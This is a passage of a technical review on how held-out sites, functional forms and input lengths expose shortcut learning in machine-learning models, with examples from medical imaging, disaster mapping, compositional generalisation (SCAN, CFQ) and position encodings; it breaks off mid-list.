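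Shamim and colleagues attribute part of the low score to scarce data. They had checked that the test included every stage, so missing classes were not the cause. The same network, with the same kind of split, scored 84% on simulated data from 100 jet engines, which supports their view. They also suspect their training procedure. The stopping rule depended only on a second task, predicting the bearing's remaining life, so the classifier could overfit without triggering a stop.

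The labels may also be a problem. Nobody measured the damage, so the stages are just sections of the recording, such as the first 55%. A near copy of a training window therefore almost always has the same label, whether or not the vibration is related to wear. The 99.9% is good evidence of memorisation, but the 30% doesn't measure how well the network would do on another bearing, since all the chunks come from the same trial.

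### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration in medicine. Its 158,323 chest X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 93.1% on new patients from those two hospitals and 81.5% on patients in Indiana.

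The difference came largely from how common pneumonia was. The label was positive for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUROC was 86.1%. A short calculation shows why it was so high. Mount Sinai supplied about 91.5% of the images with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without. For a rule that only says "Mount Sinai" or "NIH", with ties counting as half,

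AUROC = ½ + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 ≈ 86%

The trained network could easily have used this rule. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

When the two training hospitals are scored separately, all the patients in each ranking share a hospital, so recognising it can't improve the score. The pooled network then scored 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at NIH, no better than in Indiana. Recognising hospitals had raised its score on the pooled test to 93.1%, so the fall to 81.5% in Indiana doesn't mean that the network was worse at reading lungs there.

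To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% / 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% / 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
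| 1% / 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the network did better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the original drop, because other differences between the hospitals stayed the same. But the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

Holding out a hospital didn't always lower the score. Networks trained at a single hospital scored 5 to 9 points lower at the other large hospital, but not significantly lower in Indiana.

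Researchers repeated the mistake on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, training many early detectors on collections in which the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such detectors relied on features unrelated to the disease and did much worse on data from new hospitals.

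### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathology researchers now often start from a foundation model trained on a large collection of unlabelled tissue images. This model turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller model makes the diagnosis from the embedding. If the embedding contains the hospital's signature, every diagnostic model built on it can pick up that signature.

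de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image they found the 50 nearest others in the embedding, and defined a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all images. A value below 1 means that the embedding groups images more strongly by centre than by cancer. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2.

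They also looked at cases where a simple classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training images, got the cancer type wrong. If centres didn't matter, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the test image. For the model Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. An embedding can contain a centre's signature without a diagnostic model using it, but this result connects the signature to actual errors.

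Newer models still have the problem. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 of them on images of lymph nodes with and without tumour. A simple classifier could identify the medical centre from the embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100%. It also reached 91% with a model trained on ordinary photographs, so a model can pick up the centre's signature without specialising in pathology.

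Grisi and colleagues score each image by comparing its distance to images with the same diagnosis from another centre with its distance to images with a different diagnosis from its own centre. The score is negative if the images from its own centre are closer. The share of images with a score of zero or below ranged from 9% for the best model on this measure to 99% for the worst. An average score would not show this share, and a hospital might care most about the patients in it. Models with higher typical scores also lost less accuracy when the researchers gave diagnostic models a shortcut to learn.

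Correcting for the hospital signature helps only partly. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) studied 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), they found that standardising stain colours and adjusting the embeddings for each centre did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres. In one case from this research, described in analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, a model called a clearly malignant sample healthy because the hospital it came from had supplied almost only healthy samples.

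A model can also score higher at a new hospital. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 92.3% on internal cases and 97.4% at an outside centre for predicting TTF-1, a protein that helps to identify lung cancers. Zech and colleagues had warned that this could happen if, for example, the outside cases were clearer or more carefully labelled. A negative generalisation gap therefore doesn't prove that a model has no shortcuts, since easier cases may hide the drop in accuracy that shortcuts cause.

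### Holding out whole disasters

Each new disaster is a new site for a model that assesses damage. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) used pairs of satellite images from before and after each disaster to classify whether a tile, a small square of the image, contained any damaged building. It averaged the results of four foundation models on two datasets, xView2 (19 disasters) and BRIGHT (11 disasters in the paper's version).

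Balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, was 80.7% on xView2 and 81.8% on BRIGHT when the researchers split tiles at random. It fell to 63.8% and 56.8% when they held out whole disasters.

They then tested how well damage could be predicted without the images. With random splits, a rule that scored every tile by its disaster's overall damage rate had an AUROC of 82.1% on xView2 and 71.5% on BRIGHT. This rule can't be applied to a new disaster, whose damage rate is unknown. A classifier given only details such as the hazard type and satellite sensor had a balanced accuracy of 72.5% on xView2 and 60.0% on BRIGHT with random splits, but only about 50%, which is chance, on new disasters.

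A classifier that used only the number of buildings in a tile had a balanced accuracy of 62.9% and 65.3% on new disasters. On BRIGHT, it did better than the classifier that used both images. This is partly because a tile with more buildings is more likely to contain a damaged one. If each building has an independent probability p of damage, a tile with n buildings has a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, that is 5% for one building and 64% for twenty. This relation holds in every disaster, so testing on new disasters doesn't expose a model that relies on it.

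The images from before the disaster, which can't show any damage, also gave 57.7% and 57.1% on new disasters. In a further check, the researchers swapped images between tiles with the same disaster and label, so the "before" and "after" pictures showed different places. Balanced accuracy fell by only about 2 points, which suggests that the classifiers relied little on comparing the same place before and after the disaster.

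Shibli and colleagues caution that these controls show which clues were available, not which ones the image classifiers used. The BRIGHT result also has a more ordinary explanation. Its "after" images come from radar, and the researchers had not adapted the foundation models to radar.

### The dispute over maps

Ecologists map quantities such as forest biomass by training a model on plots where people have measured the trees, then using it to predict the rest from satellite and climate data. A random split gives most test plots a close neighbour in training, and because nearby plots tend to be similar, a model can do well by in effect copying the neighbour. Spatial cross-validation prevents this by holding out whole blocks of land, or by removing training plots within some distance of the test plots.

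Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, compared random and spatial validation on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass under random validation, but almost none under spatial validation. They concluded that a map can appear accurate even when its satellite and climate data have little to do with biomass.

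Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. In a numerical experiment on biomass mapping, they found that random cross-validation came closer to the map's true accuracy than spatial cross-validation, which was too pessimistic. When the plots were strongly clustered, random cross-validation was inaccurate too, but spatial cross-validation was still further off. They recommend choosing test locations at random from the whole area of the map, which gives an unbiased estimate without assumptions about how similar nearby locations are.

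A simplified example shows how both results can be right. Suppose the correlation between the biomass of two plots d kilometres apart is e^(−d/50), and a model predicts each place from its nearest training plot. The best such prediction explains a share e^(−2d/50) of the variation, which is 82% at 5 km and 2% at 100 km. Suppose also that half of the land is about 5 km from a training plot and the other half about 100 km. Across the whole map, the model explains about 42% of the variation. If 80% of the plots are in the well-covered half, random cross-validation gives about 66%, because it tests the model where the plots are. Spatial cross-validation with a separation of 100 km gives 2%.

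The right accuracy figure depends on how the map will be used. For use across the whole area it is 42%, because copying a nearby plot is a legitimate way to predict there. For extending the map to a region without plots it is 2%, because the model has no neighbours to copy. Ploton and colleagues have a good case that random validation can't show whether a model has learned how biomass depends on climate and vegetation. Wadoux and colleagues are right that the accuracy of a particular map is a separate question, and that making a test harder doesn't make its estimate more accurate.

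### Matching the test to the place of use

The same reasoning applies to hospitals as to the schools in Keevers's example. A hospital that trains a model for its own use needs to hold out patients, while a company that sells a model to other hospitals needs to hold out hospitals, preferably many, because a single outside hospital may be unusually easy or hard.

A model used at only one hospital can still learn a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for emergency patients. This shortcut would still work on held-out patients, but it would stop working if the hospital rearranged its scanners.

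Some shortcuts are present at every site. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube, and this will work at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. But the model will fail on new patients who don't have a tube yet, and they are the ones who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues similarly concluded from the COVID-19 detectors that good results at a new hospital don't guarantee that a model is using signs of the disease, since the new hospital may share the shortcut.

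## Holding out functional forms

To expose shortcuts that work at every site, a designer can change the functional form, the rule that generates a case. The designer can change the disturbance and keep the task the same. For example, they might train an image classifier on one kind of noise and test it on another, or test a detector on steering vectors (directions added to a language model's activations) built by a method not used in training. Alternatively, the designer can change the structure of the task by testing a new rule or a new combination of familiar parts.

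In both designs, a new kind of noise can be almost identical to one in the training data, whereas a hospital is either in the data or it isn't. Somebody therefore has to measure how much the new forms differ from the old ones before a test can show that a model works on new forms.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories (chance accuracy 6.25%). Networks trained on a single distortion consistently beat human observers on it. The distortions included uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Although these two look much alike to people, a network trained on either one scored close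 to chance on the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion barely helped. The researchers trained networks on every distortion in the experiment except one of the two noises. These networks handled all eight conditions they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the noisy pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects. Any test on a new form needs a comparison like this, because a low score might otherwise only mean that the cases are impossible.

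A network may need different strategies for the two kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves the untouched pixels at their exact values, so a network can discard the extreme pixels and rely on the rest. Uniform noise slightly alters every pixel, so discarding extremes helps little. If this explanation is right, the networks learned to undo one kind of damage and did not become better at recognising damaged objects in general.

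### Likeness to the training distortions

Many researchers try to make image classifiers robust through augmentation, training them on randomly altered copies of the images. They often test the classifiers on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each at several strengths. To keep the test fair, they exclude ImageNet-C's exact corruptions from their augmentations.

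*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution isn't enough. For example, networks trained on shifted and rotated pictures did better on motion blur, although they had never trained on blur. The augmentation sometimes laid several shifted copies of a picture over one another, which looks much like blur.

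To measure likeness, they ran pictures through a network trained without the augmentations under study, and recorded how much a transformation t changed the numbers in its last hidden layer:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Here h(x) is the list of numbers for picture x. An obvious distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is the gap between their average values of f. Mintun and colleagues instead used the minimal sample distance, which compares the corruption's average with the single closest transformation in a large sample from the scheme:

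distance = min over sampled a of ‖f(a) − average f of the corruption‖

A small experiment shows why they preferred the minimal distance to the distance between averages. They trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (also called salt-and-pepper noise), then tested them on impulse noise. Errors stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. The minimal distance also stayed small, but the distance between averages grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the errors poorly.

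They then combined nine simple transformations into 512 augmentation schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's minimal distance and the trained network's error was above 0.6. The correlation was low for brightness changes, perhaps because brightness varies so much between ordinary pictures.

If augmentation improves robustness because it resembles the test corruptions, the improvement should shrink on corruptions that resemble it less. The researchers built 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were very different from the originals. They adjusted the strengths so that an ordinarily trained network had about the same error rate on the new corruptions (57.7%) as on the originals (58.1%). The table shows how much each augmentation method reduced the error rate, in percentage points.

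| Augmentation method | Original corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix (mixtures of simple transformations) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix tied on the original benchmark, but on the new one AugMix kept more than half of its benefit, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its own. Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

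These averages depend heavily on which corruptions are in the benchmark. If it had left out two of the ten new ones, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done almost no better than ordinary training. One of the two is a noise that resembles impulse noise, although it was far away by the distance measure. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the corruptions themselves into dissimilar groups for validation and testing. Ten or fifteen kinds of corruption are a very small sample of all possible kinds, even if each one alters many pictures.

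### Faults that training only imitates

Engineers often can't train on the faults they expect, so they train on substitutes. Radiation, for example, can flip bits in the memory that stores a network's weights. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) describes networks that repair some of this damage while running. In training, Ma and Bloom blanked out contiguous blocks of inputs or weights, or reversed the signs of a block of weights. In the test, they simulated each radiation strike by flipping a run of neighbouring bits. The probability of a run of length m was proportional to m^(−2.2), up to 256 bits, so about a third of the strikes hit more than one bit.

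To measure the effect of the mismatch, they also trained networks on the exact test faults. Averaged over six prediction tasks, the extra error caused by the faults differed by only 3.3% between the two kinds of training. On individual tasks, the networks trained on the exact faults had between 12% less and 6% more extra error than the others.

The comparison depended on severity as well as form. In the researchers' first version, the exact faults were about six times milder than the substitutes, and training on them appeared about 6% worse on average. The 3.3% comes from a version in which the two were roughly equally severe.

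Training transferred much better here than between the two noises Geirhos and colleagues studied. But Ma and Bloom designed the substitutes to resemble the test faults, using contiguous blocks to imitate damage to neighbouring bits. All the networks also had the same repair mechanism, which detects unusually large deviations in a row of numbers and can correct them whatever their cause. The difference may therefore be small more because of this mechanism than because of what the networks learned from the substitutes.

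The mix of faults also determined which defence worked better. Ma and Bloom compared their method with a standard error-correcting code that repairs single flipped bits. They measured how much damage each could take before the prediction error rose by 5%. When 10% of strikes hit several bits, their method withstood 0.75 times as much damage as the code, but when 40% did, it withstood 1.31 times as much.

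### Familiar words in new combinations

A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced the SCAN dataset to test whether neural networks can do the same. The task is to translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. A small grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, so the intended rule is known exactly. To translate "x twice", for instance, a model should translate x and repeat the result.

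They trained recurrent networks, then a standard design for translation, in 180 configurations. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration for each split and of the configuration with the best overall accuracy.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best for this split | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | Up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
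| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% | 0.08% |

No test command in the random split occurs in training, but the network mostly had to join shorter commands it had already seen. Most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after". Even when training covered just 2% of the commands, it contained every one of these shorter commands in the test set, each about eight times on average. With only 4% of the commands in training, the network got about 93% of the others right.

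The difference between "turn left" and "jump" shows that the networks relied on training examples that used an action in many combinations. "Walk left" translates as LTURN WALK, so LTURN appeared in many combinations even when the words "turn left" appeared in none. JUMP appeared in training only as the translation of the bare command. The network's internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is identical. The closest command to "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15. The network hadn't grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it didn't apply what it had learned about combining them to "jump".

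The network scored 90% on "turn left", but this did not mean that it had learned the rule. In a typical run it translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. All 45 of its errors were on instructions that joined another command to "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

One objection to the "jump" split is that it is unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". A learner that has only seen "jump" on its own might reasonably treat it as a special case. Lake and Baroni responded by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data. The best network scored 38.3% on the rest with 8 of these commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had worked out the rule would not have needed so many examples.

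*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoids the objection by testing new phrases, such as "jump around right", whose words had already appeared in other combinations during training. Recurrent networks still failed. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review, describes their behaviour as a fuzzy kind of generalisation by similarity, which is enough to do well on a random split. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that even success on SCAN would not necessarily show strong generalisation.

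### A measure of how new the combinations are

Lake and Baroni chose by judgement which combinations to hold out. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced this judgement with a calculation. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), contains 239,357 English questions, largely about films, which a model must translate into database queries. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded how it combined the rules in each one.

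They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. A good split makes the compounds in training and test as different as possible but keeps each atom equally common in both. Otherwise, a model might score low only because the test contained unfamiliar words or constructions.

To measure the difference, let p_k be the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The divergence is

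D = 1 − Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and test have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With α = 0.5, training and test count equally and any mismatch in frequency raises the divergence, which suits the aim of keeping atoms equally common in both sets.

With α = 0.1, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it does. A training share of 45% gives a factor of 0.45^0.1, or 0.92, while a share of 5% still gives 0.74 and a share of zero gives 0. This suits the compounds because a model may be able to recall a combination it has seen even occasionally.

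A toy example has two verbs, "directed" and "produced", and two types of question, "Who…?" and "Did Nolan…?". These are four atoms, and they make four compounds. Suppose that 45% of the training questions ask who directed a film and 45% ask whether Nolan produced one, while the other two combinations make up 5% each. The test set reverses these shares. Every verb and every question type still appears in half of the questions on both sides, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is

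1 − 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.15

The next table makes the rare combinations even rarer, with the test set always reversing the training shares.

| Training share of each rare combination | Compound divergence (α = 0.1) | The same with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |

With α = 0.1, most of the increase comes when the last examples of a combination disappear from training. The CFQ calculation works the same way but gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside a larger one, to avoid counting them twice.

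To build a split, an algorithm adds questions one by one to the training or test set, choosing whichever question brings the two divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question when it gets stuck. On CFQ, the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits have a compound divergence of about 0.70 and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. An older method, which ensures that no query pattern in the test set occurs in training, has a compound divergence of 0.008 on the same data. A pattern can therefore be absent from training even though nearly all the combinations inside it occur there.

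Keysers and colleagues trained three standard designs on random and MCD splits of both datasets, with these mean accuracies:

| Model | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention (recurrent) | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

They also built splits between these extremes, and accuracy fell as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test cases accounted for only 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), accuracy also falls with compound divergence for models designed to recombine familiar parts.

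Compound divergence does not fully predict accuracy. The models did worse on a split by output length than its divergence would predict, probably because the length itself had changed between training and test. Accuracy at the same divergence can also differ between datasets. At a divergence of 0.2, the models were still almost perfect on SCAN but not on CFQ.

Keysers and colleagues also warn against choosing a model's settings on validation data with the same divergence from the training data as the test set. This leaks information about the shift, and the score then shows only that a model can be adapted to one known kind of novelty. They chose their own settings on a random split.

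### What later models achieve

Large language models have since done much better on these splits. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, averaged 95.0% on the three MCD splits of CFQ, where the best specialised designs had stayed below 91%. In their method, a language model first breaks a question into its grammatical parts. The method then picks examples that cover those parts from a pool of 1,000, about 1% of the training set. Finally, the model translates a series of simpler questions that build up to the original one. An earlier version of the method scored 99.7% on SCAN.

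So neural networks can handle new combinations, but the test had become easier in two ways. First, the prompts demonstrate how to take a sentence apart, which is a large part of the intended rule. Second, the model was trained on a lot of ordinary English, where "jump" occurs in many of the same constructions as "walk", so a combination missing from the SCAN training set may no longer be new to the model.

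Pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) adapted two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to the same datasets. They compared fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answer piece by piece, with reinforcement learning, which scores complete answers. The table gives the better result from their two reward schemes.

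| Test | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |

On "turn left", both models did worse than the much smaller recurrent networks of 2017. One reason may be that Lake and Baroni had repeated the bare command until it made up a tenth of the training examples, and their networks did worse without the repetition. When the fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often produced a structure that was common in training, as a pattern-matching model would.

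Performance on held-out forms can depend heavily on the variety of the training data. COGS is a dataset for translating English sentences into logical formulas, and part of its test set contains sentence structures missing from training. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that transformers went from about 2% to above 90% on this part when the training data included a greater variety of related structures. The added data may have made the rule easier to learn, but it also made the test structures less unusual. These two effects are hard to separate without a measure of how far the test structures are from the training data.

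### New names for old categories

A test can appear to use new forms when only the labels are new. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier to answer yes-or-no policy questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. To test whether it could apply policies it had not trained on, they wrote a separate set of 52 narrow categories in 12 broad classes. The generated part of the training data has 73 categories in 11 classes. That part has fifteen categories of hateful content where the test has four, and one broad class for crime where the test has three. Its category "Indiscriminate Weapons" roughly corresponds to "WMDs" in the test.

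They argue that good results can't come from memorising the training labels, because the test labels differ in name, grouping and level of detail. That is true of the labels, but a text about nerve gas contains the same words whether its category is "Indiscriminate Weapons" or "WMDs". Ten of the twelve broad classes in the test have a loose counterpart in training. If a model recognises the old categories by their typical vocabulary, it can detect a new category that merges several of them by answering yes whenever it would have recognised any of the old ones.

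Some of the changes do require a new rule. The training categories divide sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test categories divide it by whether there was consent, and a model can't derive the second distinction from the first. The test also pairs each text that violates the policy with one that violates a closely related policy, which is a strength of the design because a model can't pass by flagging everything harmful.

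These scores should, however, be compared with that of a rule that always reports a violation. On the validation set, the original language model never reported a violation and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the cases were violations. The rule would therefore have an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 77%. Training on public safety data gave an F1 score of 61.1%, which Calvi and colleagues present as generalisation to unseen policies. Adding examples written for their own training categories raised this to 84.4%.

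That gain might partly reflect how the examples were made, because the same language models wrote the added training data and the validation set, both by rewriting harmless texts. The final classifier's score of 91.3% on a test set written by different language models is better evidence, although the rewriting method was similar. Separate scores for the two broad classes with no counterpart in training would come closest to a test of new forms.

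### Which measures predict transfer

The successful measures for image corruptions and for CFQ both give little weight to how typical the test cases are of the training data. Minimal sample distance depends on the nearest training transformation, and compound divergence depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all. Giving typicality little weight makes sense if networks can learn from rare examples, as they did with impulse noise. But a few examples aren't always enough, since eight combined "jump" commands raised accuracy only to 38.3%.

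Another measure involves only the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the shapes, colours and other properties of objects in computer-generated scenes. They held out cubes and cylinders of certain colours. With eight colours, the model's accuracy at naming the shape fell by 99% on the held-out combinations, to far below the 33% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned to use colour as a shortcut to shape. More training data of the same kind made the problem slightly worse, but raising the number of colours to 216 improved accuracy by up to 89 percentage points.

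Accuracy on new combinations was closely related to the normalised mutual information between attributes in training. This is 0 when knowing an object's colour reveals nothing about its shape, and rises as colour becomes more informative. But the measure can also change with the number of colours, so the relation may partly reflect how varied the training data were. Suppose cubes take half of the colours, cylinders take the other half and spheres take all of them, with the three shapes equally common. Colour then provides 0.67 bits of information about shape, however many colours there are. A common version of the measure divides this by the average uncertainty about the two attributes, which grows with the number of colours. The result falls from 0.29 with eight colours to 0.14 with 216, although colour is just as informative about shape.

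*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measures how much a model's internal encodings of different features interfere with one another. On SCAN, this measure ranked the combinations by difficulty significantly better than chance for all models whose accuracy wasn't near the top or bottom of the range. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how well a model's internal representations preserve the way a whole is built from its parts.

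Such measures can help find the cases where a particular model will fail. They are less suitable for defining a common test because the distances differ between models. If a designer built the test forms from combinations that one model represents badly, that model would start at a disadvantage. Compound divergence avoids this because it depends only on the data, but it requires a record of the rules behind every case, which generated datasets such as CFQ have and data collected from hospitals or factories usually lack.

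## Holding out durations

A designer can hold out durations by training a model on short cases and testing it on longer ones. Length is easier to measure than the novelty of a functional form, because the designer can count seconds, tokens or steps. But the result can be hard to interpret, because a model that follows the intended rule may still do worse on longer cases.

### Events, inputs and solutions

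"Duration" can mean the length of an input, a solution, or an event in a signal. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The instructions are about equally long for 3 and 15 disks, but the shortest solution grows from 7 moves to 32,767. Finding a name in a long document instead involves a long input and a short answer.

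Changing the length of an event can also change the information in a model's input. Suppose a detector takes 30-second windows of sensor data and was trained on ten-second offsets, so nearly every window with an offset also contained a sharp jump. A ten-minute offset fills 20 windows, and only the first and last are likely to contain a jump. The signal looks steady in the others, and the detector can't tell that the reading is wrong unless it has the sensor's normal level for comparison. A low score on long offsets might then mean only that the task has become impossible.

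Scoring whole events instead of windows has the opposite effect. If a detector flags each window independently with probability 10%, it will flag at least one of 20 windows with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. It would seem much better at long events without having learned anything about them.

### Length and position as surface signatures

Length can itself be a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a fake-news classifier trained on fake articles averaging 117 words and real ones averaging 35. On a second dataset, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, the classifier labeled nearly all the articles fake, and its F1 score fell to about 0.005. The paper concludes that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake. This is plausible, but any other feature that the new articles shared with the old fake ones would have had the same effect. Shortening the fake articles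 to 35 words would be a more direct test.

A model can use the length of a text without counting its words. Many text classifiers average the vectors that represent the tokens, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that this average tends to get smaller as a text gets longer. If the vectors were independent and centred on zero, the average's typical size would be proportional to 1/√N for N tokens, so it would be about 1.8 times as large for a 35-word article as for a 117-word one. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that tracking length can also help models that generate text, because they have to predict when the text ends.

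Position can also be a signature. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually receive information about each token's position, called a position encoding. A learned absolute encoding has a separate trained vector for each position. A rotary encoding rotates each token's internal vectors by an angle proportional to its position. When the network compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the comparison depends on the distance between the tokens, not their absolute positions.

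Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared rotary and absolute position encodings on a simple task, copying the token a fixed number of places before the end. They trained small networks on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. When the target was one place back, the rotary network's accuracy fell only from 100% at length 12 to 83% at length 48. The network with absolute encoding was perfect at the training lengths but scored about 7% beyond them, where guessing would give 5%. It had learned to attend to particular positions within the training range, and the vectors for later positions had never been trained.

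The rotary network kept the right rule, but its attention became diluted. A transformer's attention weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little weight from the target. For this task, the researchers' fitted curve gives the target a weight of roughly

1 / (0.82 + 0.022 × (L − 1))

at length L, which is 94% at length 12 and 54% at length 48. The network still attended most to the correct place at every length.

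If a model's performance collapses on inputs longer than those in training, that is weak evidence about the rule the model learned, unless training covered all the positions in the test. Designers can cover them by placing short examples at random positions in a long window. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, instead drew the position values at random during training, which improved results on longer inputs.

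### A task that extends and one that does not

Transformers generalize to longer inputs much better on some tasks than on others, even when training covers every position. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can compute. RASP programs can't contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also rules out most arithmetic on positions. For example, a program can find the next or previous position, but not the middle of the input.

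According to their RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

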